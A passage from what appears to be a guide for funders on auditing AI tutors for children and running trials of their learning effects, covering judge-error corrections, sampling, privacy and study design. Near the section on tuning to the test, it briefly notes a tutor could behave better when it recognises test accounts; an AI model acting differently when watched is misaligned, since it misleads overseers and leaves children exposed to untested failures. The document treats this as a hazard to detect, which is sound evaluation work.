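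Better instructions may not fix this. In *AutoSim* (2026), simulated users of a search tool averaged 37.5 words a message, while real users averaged 12.8. Software could still easily distinguish the two when the model was told to be terse or shown real messages. Retraining the simulator helped more. But the retrained simulated students in the study by Scarlatos and colleagues were too terse, averaging 2.3 words a turn when real students averaged 4.1, and they all behaved much alike.

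Adak and colleagues list further hazards, including simulated students that only act confused and judges that share the simulator's biases. The evaluator should at least use models from different companies for the student and the judge.

Real messages make better test cases than simulated students for ordinary behaviour. With proper permission, the evaluator can take a past conversation, stop it where the student objects or asks for the answer, and have the tutor write the next reply. This keeps the child's spelling and impatience, but it tests only one reply at a time. Simulated students are more useful for long conversations and for dangers that are rare in real ones. To test for false agreement, the evaluator can script the student's objections, as Kasneci and Kasneci did.

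### How many conversations to test

Suppose the evaluator tests 300 conversations and finds no failures. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of finding no failures would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The evaluator can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of conversations gives about the same limit.

A failure rate just under 1% could still mean nearly 10,000 failures in a million conversations. It is better to test for the most serious failures by simulating the situations where they could occur. Auditors will learn much more about how the tutor handles disclosures of abuse from 300 simulated ones than from 3,000 conversations about fractions.

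When there are some failures, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about

1.96 × √[p(1 − p) / n],

where p is the measured rate and n is the number of conversations. If 14% of 500 conversations fail, the margin is about 3 points, so the true rate is probably between 11% and 17%. Halving the margin takes four times as many conversations.

The formula assumes that the conversations are independent. Ten conversations from each of 50 students contain less information than one from each of 500, because a student who demands answers on Monday will probably do so again on Tuesday. If the correlation between one student's conversations is 0.2, the 500 conversations from 50 students provide about as much information as 180 independent ones, and the margin grows to about 5 points. The simplest remedy is to draw one conversation per student.

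Language models can also answer the same message differently each time. A tutor that fails a test one time in five will usually pass if the test is run only once, so the evaluator should repeat the most important tests.

### The supervised pilot

A pilot can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. Children may photograph their worksheets sideways, share an account or use the tutor to talk about football. Teachers should watch the first sessions and read the transcripts soon afterwards. If teachers approve the tutor's messages before students see them, the evaluator should count failures in the tutor's original drafts, because the approved versions include the teachers' corrections.

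Pilots are too small to measure rare harms. If 100 students have eight conversations each, and the tutor mishandles one conversation in 1,000, there is a 45% chance that the pilot will include no mishandled conversations. The school should therefore run drills. A member of staff can log in to a test account on a Thursday evening, type a worrying message and record how long the safeguarding lead takes to respond. The school and funder should agree beforehand which results would stop the pilot.

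### Sampling real conversations

Once the tutor is in general use, the evaluator should read some conversations that the software has flagged and some that it hasn't. Suppose the software flags 2,000 of the 100,000 conversations in a month. The evaluator reads 200 of the flagged conversations and finds 120 real failures, then reads 300 of the others and finds six more.

| Group | Conversations | Failures in the sample | Estimated failures |
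|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,000 | 60% | 1,200 |
| Not flagged | 98,000 | 2% | 1,960 |

The overall failure rate is about 3.2%, and most of the failures are in conversations that the software did not flag. Combining the samples directly would give 126 failures in 500, or 25%, because the evaluator read a disproportionate number of flagged conversations. The estimate for the unflagged group is rough because it depends on six conversations, but an evaluator who read only flagged conversations would have missed that group.

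The evaluator has to draw the sample of logs. A supplier that chooses which logs to send can leave out the worst ones, or can leave out crashed sessions without meaning to mislead, even though the problems may have occurred in those sessions.

### Correcting for an imperfect judge

People can't read 100,000 conversations a month, so evaluators often use a language model as a judge. They measure its accuracy by its sensitivity (the share of real failures it flags) and its specificity (the share of sound conversations it doesn't flag). To estimate both, people label a few hundred conversations by hand and compare their labels with the judge's.

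Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.98, and it flags 8% of conversations. If the true failure rate is θ, the share it flags should be

0.70θ + 0.02(1 − θ).

Setting this equal to 0.08 and solving for θ gives

θ = (0.08 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.06 / 0.68 = 0.088.

The true rate is therefore nearly 9%, or about 88 failures in 1,000 conversations. The judge would flag 80 conversations, of which 62 would be real failures and 18 would be sound, and it would miss the other 26 failures. Statisticians call this calculation the Rogan–Gladen correction, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it in the same way.

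The accuracy of the corrected failure rate depends on the hand-labelled sample. If the specificity of 0.98 comes from 100 sound conversations with two false alarms, the real value could easily be between 0.93 and 0.995, and the corrected failure rate could be between about 2% and 11%. With 1,000 sound conversations and 20 false alarms, the failure rate's range narrows to about 7% to 10%, before accounting for uncertainty in the sensitivity. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a method for calculating the full margin of error, which evaluators should report with the rate.

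The correction is nearly useless when the judge is weak. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the corrected estimate becomes unstable when its denominator, sensitivity plus specificity minus one, is small. With a sensitivity of 0.30 and a specificity of 0.80, the denominator is 0.10, so one extra percentage point in the share flagged adds ten percentage points to the estimated failure rate.

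Judges can be that insensitive in practice. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge that monitored software handling live transactions caught only about a fifth of the kinds of defect present. If such a judge flags almost nothing, the true rate could still be high. If a judge flags fewer conversations than its false-alarm rate predicts, the formula gives a negative rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets such results to zero, but an evaluator of a children's tutor should first check whether the false-alarm rate is right.

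The hand-labelled conversations also have to resemble the ones the judge will read. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) makes this a condition for using the correction. A judge checked only on tidy simulated dialogues may do much worse when children type things like "idk" and "wot".

### Children's privacy in log review

Removing names doesn't make a conversation anonymous, because a child may mention her street, her brother's illness or the shop her mother runs. Reviewers should read transcripts in a secure system that doesn't allow downloads, and see only as much of each conversation as they need to score it. When they are assessing the teaching, the software can usually hide personal passages first.

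The logs should still be traceable, though, because if a reviewer finds a sign of abuse that the software missed, someone has to be able to identify the child. The school can keep the list that matches codes to names, and the reviewer can send the child's code to the safeguarding lead. Because that list exists, the transcripts still count as personal data under British data-protection law.

The Department for Education limits what suppliers can do with monitoring data, so the funder should define monitoring to include independent audits from the start, and say so in the privacy notice that children and parents see. Lucas notes that the government proposed certification after the data regulator found recurring compliance gaps, so the evaluator should also check who has opened the logs.

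### England's three running measures

England's standards require regular reports for teachers on offloading, emotional engagement and time spent. A supplier could improve each of these figures without improving the tutor, and a school could misread each one.

| Measure | How a supplier could game it | How a school could misread it | A useful check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offloading requested and delivered | Count only full solutions, and give the answer away over four "hints" | Requests fall because students have moved to another chatbot | Read a random sample and count how often the tutor supplied the decisive step |
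| Emotional engagement | Detect only a short list of English words | A story about a funeral looks like distress, and a child who hides her distress looks fine | Plant test messages and count how many the software notices |
| Duration | Split one long evening into several short sessions | A slow reader, or a window left open, looks like overuse | Report active minutes a day and problems finished |

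Offloading rates are especially easy to misread. Suppose students ask the tutor to do their work 1,000 times in October and 2,000 times in November, and it complies 100 times each month. The rate falls from 10% to 5%, but the tutor does students' work just as often. Schools should therefore see both the number of requests and the number of times the tutor complied.

These figures are better for noticing changes than for ranking products, because the standards don't specify exactly how to calculate them. A sudden drop in emotional messages might mean that children feel better, that they have learned teachers see the reports, or that the detector broke in the last update.

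### Results by language, disability and age

A tutor can do well on average and still fail some children. The department expects filters to work in different languages and with common misspellings, and to adapt to students with special educational needs and disabilities. An audit should test the teaching in the same way, for example by checking whether the tutor treats a dyslexic student's spelling as a mathematical mistake, or whether a child can talk it into giving the answer in Polish but not in English.

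A random sample may include too few children from small groups to show how often the tutor fails them. If a random sample of 500 includes 25 children who are still learning English, and the tutor fails none of them, its failure rate for such children could still be 11%. The evaluator should sample more conversations from these groups, then give those conversations less weight when calculating the overall rate.

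Comparing many groups also creates false alarms. If the evaluator compares ten groups with the average, and each comparison has a 5% chance of finding a difference that isn't real, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. A bad result for one group is a reason to collect a fresh sample from it quickly, and to act at once if the failure is dangerous.

The judge needs a separate check for each group, since it may miss more failures in Welsh than in English. Simulated students are a weak substitute here because they may misrepresent groups that are scarce in the training data, as Scarlatos and colleagues warn. Age matters for scoring as well as sampling, since a reply that suits a fifteen-year-old may baffle a seven-year-old. Teachers of each age group should therefore write the scoring guide for it.

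Disability records are sensitive, so the school should attach only a broad disability category to each transcript. The evaluator shouldn't publish results for groups so small that people could recognise a child.

### Re-testing after a model change

The department expects suppliers to test new versions for safety before release. The funder's evaluator should also run the contract's tests on any new model and after any large change to the prompt or filters. Testing the old and new versions on the same conversations makes the comparison much more precise.

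Suppose the old version fails 70 of 500 test conversations and the new one fails 50. If each version was tested on a different set of conversations, the improvement is 4 percentage points with a margin of error of 4, so it could be luck. If both were tested on the same conversations, and 30 failed only with the old version while 10 failed only with the new one, the margin is about 2.5 points and the improvement is probably real. The evaluator should still read those ten new failures. If the tutor promises to keep abuse secret in one of them, having 20 fewer failures overall doesn't make up for it.

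The judge also needs re-testing when the tutor's model changes. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* notes that reusing the judge's old accuracy figures assumes it makes the same errors on the new model as on the old one. Suppose the new tutor leaks answers more subtly, so the judge's sensitivity falls from 0.70 to 0.50 and it flags 6% of conversations instead of 8%. Using the old figures, the failure rate appears to fall from 8.8% to 5.9%, but it is really 8.3%.

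To catch unannounced changes to the tutor, the evaluator can run the same 100 conversations every week. If the tutor normally fails two of them, seven or more failures should prompt a full re-test, because chance alone would produce that many in fewer than one week in 200.

### Reporting incidents

Complaints from children, parents and teachers will reveal some failures. England's standards require a formal complaints process that can resolve safety problems quickly. A contract should add deadlines, such as the same day for anything that puts a child in danger and a week for a wrong answer that affected a whole class. The report on each failure should record which version of the tutor was in use, the messages just before the failure, who received an alert and what the supplier changed.

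The supplier should also search for the same failure in other schools' logs and tell those schools what it finds. A single report from Leeds may be the first sign of a fault that affects every student using that version. After the fix, the evaluator should add several variations of the incident to the test set, because a supplier can easily block one exact phrase without correcting the underlying fault.

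Funders shouldn't reward a low number of reports. A school that makes reporting easy will get more reports than one where nobody knows the form exists, even if the tutor behaves the same way in both. The random sample is a better measure of how common failures are.

### When a supplier tunes the tutor to the test

Macina and colleagues warn that developers could optimise a tutor for their benchmark's scoring model and end up with worse tutoring. This can happen without cheating. A supplier will fix the failures it sees in testing, and after enough rounds the tutor may handle the test conversations well but little else.

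The tests stay secret only until the evaluator uses them, because every test conversation passes through the supplier's servers. The evaluator should therefore replace some conversations after each round with new ones based on recent logs. It should also compare the tutor's results on old and new conversations. If a tutor passes 98% of 500 old conversations but only 90% of 500 new ones of similar difficulty, the gap is too large to be luck, and the supplier has probably tuned the tutor to the old ones.

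A tutor could also behave better when it is being tested. Accounts with no history that send hundreds of messages at three in the morning are easy to recognise as tests. The evaluator should use accounts that look like students' and spread the tests over normal school hours. If the tutor still does much better in tests than in the sample of real conversations, the funder should rely on the results from the real conversations.

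## Measuring whether students learn more

An audit measures what a tutor writes, not what students can do later, so a tutor can pass every test in an audit without helping anyone learn. Cao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 give 199 American college students feedback on practice tasks, in an experiment summarised in a November 2026 review by Walker, Fesler and colleagues. Some students got the answer and an explanation straight away, while others got encouragement and hints before the answer, an approach similar to the one in England's standards. The students given hints felt more encouraged and more independent, but they scored lower on the test afterwards.

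College students in an online experiment are a poor guide to how children learn, so this result doesn't justify dropping the hints. But an auditor applying England's rules would have passed the version that taught less. Fütterer and colleagues (2026), also in that review, added prompts about learning strategies to a chatbot for 241 German students in grades 7 to 9. The students learned no more than others did with ordinary ChatGPT.

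Suppliers sometimes offer an easier measure of learning. Goblins, an American company whose mathematics tutor is also called Goblins, scores the tutor's conversations on, for example, how quickly it identifies a misconception. The company's chief executive, Sawyer Altman, reports in *What Makes Goblins' Pedagogy So Effective?* that these scores correlate strongly with state test results. But students who are good at mathematics probably have smoother conversations as well as higher test scores, so the correlation would appear even if the tutor taught nothing. The only way to find out whether the tutor helps students learn more is to compare students who are offered it with similar students who aren't.

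### Choosing the comparison

Random assignment makes the two groups similar on average, including in ways nobody measured, such as motivation. The funder still has to decide what the comparison students do. If students with the tutor get an extra hour of mathematics a week and the others go home, the trial measures the combined effect of the extra hour and the tutor. The comparison students should spend the same amount of time on whatever the school would otherwise use, such as worksheets or its current software.

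A Cambridge experiment with students aged 16 to 18 compared Khanmigo with a human tutor and with web search. The first comparison shows whether the software could replace a person, and the second shows whether it adds anything to what students can already get for free. A funder that can afford only one comparison should compare the software with whatever it would choose instead.

Schools often refuse to join a trial in which they might get nothing. The evaluator can promise to give the comparison schools the tutor after a year, although the comparison then ends. The evaluator should also ask the comparison students what they use at home, since many will have a chatbot on their phones.

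### Testing without the tutor, and later

Every student should take the same test on the same day, without AI, and the markers shouldn't know who had the tutor. The test should also come after a delay. Barcaui (2025) gave 85 Brazilian business students a surprise test 45 days after they had prepared a presentation. Those who had used ChatGPT had spent 3.2 hours preparing, compared with 5.8 for the others, and they scored lower.

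A school trial can test students about six weeks after a topic ends, using familiar and new kinds of problem on that topic. It can also use the ordinary year-end examination, which the supplier can't influence but which covers so much that a gain in one topic may hardly affect the score. The results can depend on which test is used. Schechter and colleagues (2025) studied Coursemojo, an AI reading and writing tool, in 13 American schools. Students who used it scored 10.5 points higher than comparison students on the state reading test, but no better on a widely used commercial one.

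Students who miss the test can also produce a false gain. If the weakest 10% of students with the tutor skip the test and every comparison student takes it, the tutor will appear to add about 0.2 standard deviations even if it does nothing. The evaluator should budget for visiting absent students to test them.

### Counting everyone who was offered the tutor

Suppose a school system offers the tutor to 1,000 students and 400 of them use it. A year later, the 1,000 are on average 0.06 SD ahead of 1,000 similar students who weren't offered it. That is the intent-to-treat effect. If the offer did nothing for the 600 who ignored it, and none of the comparison students got hold of the tutor, the whole gain must have come from the 400. The effect on users is then

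0.06 / 0.40 = 0.15 SD.

A funder deciding whether to buy licences should use the 0.06, the effect of offering the tutor, because a funder can buy access but can't make students use it. The 0.15, the effect on students who used the tutor, is relevant to a head teacher who can get nearly everyone to use it, though students who need persuading may gain less than those who came willingly. Evaluators should never simply compare the 400 students who used the tutor with the 600 who didn't, because the two groups were probably different to begin with.

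Low use also makes an effect much harder to detect. If half as many students use the tutor, the intent-to-treat effect halves and the trial needs four times as many schools. Use was so low in the trials by Robinson and colleagues that the results gave little evidence of how well the reading tutor teaches.

### How many schools a trial needs

Students at the same school resemble one another, since they share teachers, a neighbourhood and a timetable. Testing another 50 students at one school therefore adds less information than testing 50 at a new one. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the variation in scores that lies between schools. If the evaluator randomly gives the tutor to half of the schools, the number of schools needed is about

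31.4 × (1 − R²) × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n] / δ²,

where n is the number of students tested per school, R² is the share of the variation that a pre-test explains, and δ is the effect to be detected, in SD. The 31.4 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of that size, at the usual 5% level of significance.

To detect 0.08 SD with n = 50, ρ = 0.15 and R² = 0.70, the formula gives

31.4 × 0.30 × 0.167 / 0.0064 ≈ 246 schools,

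or 123 in each group. Few funders can recruit that many, but other designs need far fewer:

| Design | Schools | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Whole schools, no pre-test | 820 | 41,000 |
| Whole schools, with a pre-test | 246 | 12,300 |
| Whole schools, with a pre-test and 200 students tested in each | 227 | 45,400 |
| One of two classes in each school, if classes are similar | 61 | 3,050 |
| One of two classes in each school, if schools group classes by ability | 166 | 8,300 |
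| Individual students within each school | 25 | 1,250 |

A pre-test reduces the number of schools needed by more than any number of extra students per school. Randomising classes within schools also helps because both groups have the same head teacher and neighbourhood, so differences between schools cancel out. The two rows for classes assume that 5% of the variation lies between classes in the same school, or 20% where schools group by ability. The Tennessee trial of Khanmigo randomised grades within schools for the same reason. This allowed it to use only 18 schools, though its margin of error was wide.

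Randomising within a school makes it more likely that comparison students will benefit from the tutor too. A teacher who has both tutored and comparison classes may use the tutor's explanations in both, and friends share passwords. If comparison students get a fifth of the benefit this way, the measured effect falls from 0.08 to 0.064 SD and the trial needs about 95 schools instead of 61, which is still far fewer than 246. Randomising individual students works best when students use the tutor in a separate timetabled session and have their own accounts.

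A pilot that gives the tutor to five of ten schools could reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, which is larger than human tutoring usually achieves. If such a pilot finds "no significant effect", the funder has learned almost nothing about whether the tutor works.

### Registering the plan in advance

The more comparisons an evaluator makes, the more likely it is that at least one will show an effect by chance. With 20 independent comparisons at the 5% significance level, a tutor that has no effect has a 64% chance of producing at least one significant result. The evaluator should therefore publish a dated plan before seeing any results. The plan should specify one main test, when students will take it, which students will be included, the exact analysis, and the few subgroups that matter. It should also specify which version of the tutor the schools will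 use and what happens if the supplier changes it during the study.

The choice of main outcome matters because a supplier could truthfully advertise a gain on a single question. In the experiment by Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, the small gain was on the question closest to what students had practised. Walker and colleagues note that there was no gain on the broader measure of learning.

### The American evidence tiers

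American suppliers often advertise an "ESSA tier". The Every Student Succeeds Act (ESSA), the main federal law on schools, sorts evidence for a programme into four levels:

| Tier | What it takes |
|---|---|
| 1, strong | At least one well-run randomised trial with a significant positive result |
| 2, moderate | At least one well-run quasi-experiment with such a result, which compares similar groups without assigning them at random |
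| 3, promising | At least one well-run correlational study with such a result, after statistical adjustment for differences between users and others |
| 4, rationale | A research-based reason to expect a benefit, with a study under way or planned |

The tiers describe a study's design, not how much students gained. A large trial that finds a gain of 0.03 SD can earn Tier 1, and a doubtful gain of 0.38 SD can earn Tier 2. One good result is also enough to earn a tier, and a supplier that ran ten trials of a useless tutor would have about a 22% chance of at least one significant positive result. A buyer should ask for every study of the product, including those that found nothing, and check that the studies tested the version now on sale.

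### What the randomised trials have found

When Fesler and colleagues reviewed 818 papers in March 2026, they found 20 with strong causal evidence, none of which studied students in American schools. By November, the number with strong causal evidence had risen to 52, including five new studies of students in American schools. Two of the five are the quasi-experiments on Coursemojo, one analyses records from the ALEKS platform, one involved 58 high-school students, and one covered a single class period. None is a randomised trial of an AI tutor over a school year. The Tennessee trial, which Oreopoulos and Low published later, helps to fill that gap. It found an effect of 0.06 to 0.08 SD for a package of practice software and AI.

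Some of the largest gains come from poorer countries. In Sierra Leone, Google's LearnLM team and Fab AI ran a randomised trial with 1,423 students in grades 7 and 8. For eight weeks, teachers built Gemini's Guided Learning mode into half of their mathematics lessons. Students worked in pairs towards objectives the teacher had set, then discussed the problems as a class. They gained 0.258 SD more than students with standard lessons, according to the summary by Walker and colleagues. This is encouraging because the tutor was part of ordinary lessons and not an extra. But Google, which supplies the tutor, helped run the trial, and the pair work and class discussion may have helped by themselves.

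World Bank researchers ran a six-week trial in Nigeria where first-year senior secondary students used Microsoft Copilot after school with guidance from teachers. English scores rose by 0.23 standard deviations (SD). In Ghana, about 1,000 students in 11 schools took part in a study of Rori, a mathematics tutor on WhatsApp. Those with Rori had two extra half-hour sessions a week for eight months and gained about 0.36 SD more than the others.

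In both countries, the students with the tutor also had more teaching time, so some of the gain may have come from having extra organised practice, whatever its form. The Ghanaian result is less certain because there were so few schools. With an intraclass correlation of 0.15, 1,000 students in 11 schools provide about as much information as 70 independent students. These results are still useful to a ministry whose realistic alternative is no extra lesson. A school in Leeds that replaced a qualified teacher's lesson with an AI tutor shouldn't expect the same gains.

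### Goblins and the problem of motivation

In 2025–26 the Deer Valley school district in Arizona gave the AI tutor Goblins to 6,000 middle-school students. Teachers chose the problems, and Goblins helped students step by step by text, voice or a shared whiteboard. Barshay (2026) reports in *Same researcher, opposite results* that students who solved at least two problems a week, or more than 50 over the year, scored 0.11 SD higher on a year-end mathematics test than similar students who used it less or not at all. Accelerate, which commissioned the study, equates this to about three extra months of learning. Barshay adds that the study can't show Goblins caused the gain, because keener students may both use it more and do better anyway.

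A small calculation shows how little motivation it would take. Suppose half of the students are keen, and keen students finish the year 0.28 SD ahead of others with the same starting scores, whatever software they use. Suppose also that 70% of the keen students solve 50 problems, compared with 30% of the rest.

| | Solved 50 or more | Solved fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Share who are keen | 70% | 30% |
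| Advantage from being keen | 0.196 SD | 0.084 SD |

The difference is 0.11 SD, even though Goblins has no effect in this example. Comparing students with similar earlier scores doesn't remove the problem, because two students with the same score in August can differ in how hard they work until May.

Factors other than motivation could also be the cause. A student who finds mathematics easy solves more problems in the same 20 minutes, so counting solved problems partly selects students who were likely to do well anyway. A student who misses a month of school solves fewer problems and also misses the lessons. Organised teachers probably set more problems and teach better. Some of the bias may be in the opposite direction, since the district encouraged teachers to use Goblins with struggling students. Nobody can tell from these data what the net bias is.

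A steady rise in scores with use wouldn't show that the tutor caused the gains either. Goblins reports that, in its own analysis, students who solved ten problems a week gained more than six extra months of learning, about twice as much as those who solved one or two. But the students who solve ten are presumably the keenest. The company's claims also vary. Altman says the University of Maryland's study found a gain of about 0.24 SD for two problems a week, more than double the figure Barshay reports.

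The district could use records it already has to check whether the heavy users also improved more than other students in reading, which Goblins doesn't teach, and whether they were already improving faster in the year before the district adopted Goblins. If either is true, motivation probably explains much of the 0.11 SD. Only a randomised trial could settle this, and Accelerate hopes to commission one.

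The usage figures don't depend on any of this. Half of the students reached two problems a week, which is unusually high for such software, although only 6% used it for half an hour a week. If Goblins adds 0.11 SD for the half who reached two problems and nothing for the others, the average gain across the district is about 0.055 SD, close to the Tennessee result.

### LitLab in Arkansas

LitLab records young children as they read stories aloud, scores their accuracy and speed, and shows the results to their teachers. Accelerate's *Can an AI Tool That Listens Help Young Children Learn to Read?* (2026) describes a study that Accelerate funded in nine Arkansas elementary schools. Eighteen teachers volunteered, and children whose families agreed used LitLab for just under 14 weeks. The researchers matched 208 of these children with 202 in other classrooms. The LitLab children scored 0.38 standard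 deviations higher on the state literacy test, with a margin of error from 0.15 to 0.60.

That is a very large effect for the time involved. The median child used LitLab for about 255 minutes, so the estimate is about 0.09 SD an hour, compared with under 0.01 for Khan Academy. Five-year-olds improve faster than twelve-year-olds, but that probably doesn't explain a roughly tenfold difference. The researchers write that the result "warrants scrutiny before it warrants confidence".

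Teachers who volunteer may teach better, and families who sign up may read more at home. The only earlier score available for matching children was a rating of "ready" or "at risk", so a child who could almost read might be matched with one who knew a few letters. The study also left out 80 LitLab users who had no close match.

The researchers had registered a plan that named scores on particular reading skills as the outcome, so readers can see that they later switched to the overall score. They switched because the skills differed by grade. All nine estimates for the separate skills were positive, but none was significant after adjustment for the number of tests. The consistent direction is weaker evidence than it may seem, because stronger teachers would also have raised all nine.

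A better version of this study would be easy to design. Researchers would recruit more than 18 volunteer teachers, give LitLab to a random half in January and to the rest in May, and give every child a detailed reading test before the study started. They would then be comparing two groups of volunteers.

### The Maryland trial and what an offer can do

A randomised trial can also be hard to interpret. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly chose 15 of 30 instructors at the University of Maryland to receive an AI study assistant for their courses in autumn 2025. The trial covered 2,379 undergraduates. Among sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 SD lower where students had access. Across all courses, they were 0.29 SD lower, a difference that was only marginally significant.

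Yet only about 15% of students with access ever used the assistant. If it harmed only those who used it, the average effect on them would be −0.37 / 0.15, or about −2.5 SD. That would drop an average student into the bottom 1%, which isn't believable. This is why Bartanen (2026) argues in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* that the results lack face validity. He adds that only two instructors ended the term with the assistant set to guide students instead of giving them answers, so the trial hardly tested tutoring.

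The offer may have affected students who never opened the assistant. For example, it could have led them to use other chatbots by signalling that using AI was fine. Students with access took part less in online course activities. The result could also be due to chance, because there were only 30 instructors and a few strict graders in one group could shift the average. The university's provost told Palmer (2026), in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*, that the study had no clear findings, and a wider launch is on hold. The trial is weak evidence about children, but it gives school funders a good reason to record what students and teachers do differently once a tutor is introduced, whether or not they use it.

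### What the trials leave out

Walker and colleagues found no evidence on whether AI tools produce long-term learning gains. A funder can cheaply find out whether its tutor does by keeping a record of the original random groups and looking up the students' exam results two years later, as long as the comparison students haven't all been given the tutor in the meantime.

There is little evidence on disadvantaged students, and some of it is worrying. In both Sierra Leone and Nigeria, students who started with higher scores gained more. In Maryland, the estimated loss was more than twice as large for students whose parents hadn't been to college. Trials are usually too small to measure such differences precisely. A trial that needs 1,250 students to detect an average effect of 0.08 SD needs about 5,000 to detect a difference of 0.08 SD between the effects on two equal-sized groups of students.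 A funder that aims to help poorer children should run the trial only with them.

Test scores can also fail to show harm. Sungu and colleagues (2026) gave randomly chosen secondary school teachers in Turkey an AI assistant for planning and assessment. These teachers' students had no change in their average exam scores, but they became less motivated and confident, according to Walker and colleagues. Nobody had told the students that their teachers were using AI. A trial of a tutor should therefore check students' motivation and wellbeing as well as their scores.

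Most trials also compare an AI tutor with ordinary practice, so they don't show whether children would have learned more if the same money had been spent on human tutoring. A funder can test this by randomly assigning struggling students to one of two programmes with the same budget per child. One provides a human tutor, and the other provides the software and uses the rest of the budget for adults to run the sessions, check attendance and help children who are stuck. If the trial instead compared $15 of software with $1,500 of tutoring, any difference in learning could be due to the difference in spending.

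### When to expand, revise or stop

Before the trial, the funder should choose the smallest gain that would justify the cost, including staff time. For a cheap tutor it might be 0.05 SD for everyone offered it. A trial of 246 schools like the one above would have a margin of error of about 0.056 SD either way, and the funder could apply this rule:

| Result | Example | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| The estimate is at least 0.05 SD and the whole range is above zero | 0.09 (0.03 to 0.15) | Expand |
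| The whole range is below 0.05 SD | −0.02 (−0.08 to 0.04) | Stop |
| Anything else | 0.03 (−0.03 to 0.09) | Revise once and run another trial |

The tutor should expand only if it has also stayed within its limits on honesty, safety and time, and if no large group has clearly lost out. A serious harm that the supplier can't fix is a reason to stop, regardless of test scores.

The school and the supplier should check the usage records before deciding what to revise. If few students opened the tutor, the school should change the timetable before anyone rewrites the prompts. If students used it as planned and learned nothing, the supplier should change how it teaches, perhaps by having it explain sooner after a failed attempt. If neither the school nor the supplier can say what it would change, the funder should stop paying for the tutor.

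The limit of one revision matters because a useless tutor has only about a 42% chance of being stopped after the first trial. It would usually get another trial, and a supplier allowed enough trials will eventually pass one by chance. With two trials, a useless tutor has about a 4% chance of being expanded, while one that really adds 0.08 SD has about a 96% chance. If the second trial doesn't meet the standard for expansion, the funder should spend the money on something else.

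A funder can test a tutor while expanding its use. If the tutor is to reach 300 schools over three years, the funder can randomly choose which schools get it first and compare their test scores with those of schools still waiting. This costs little beyond the tests, and it shows whether the tutor still works in schools that didn't volunteer, with whatever model the supplier is using by then.
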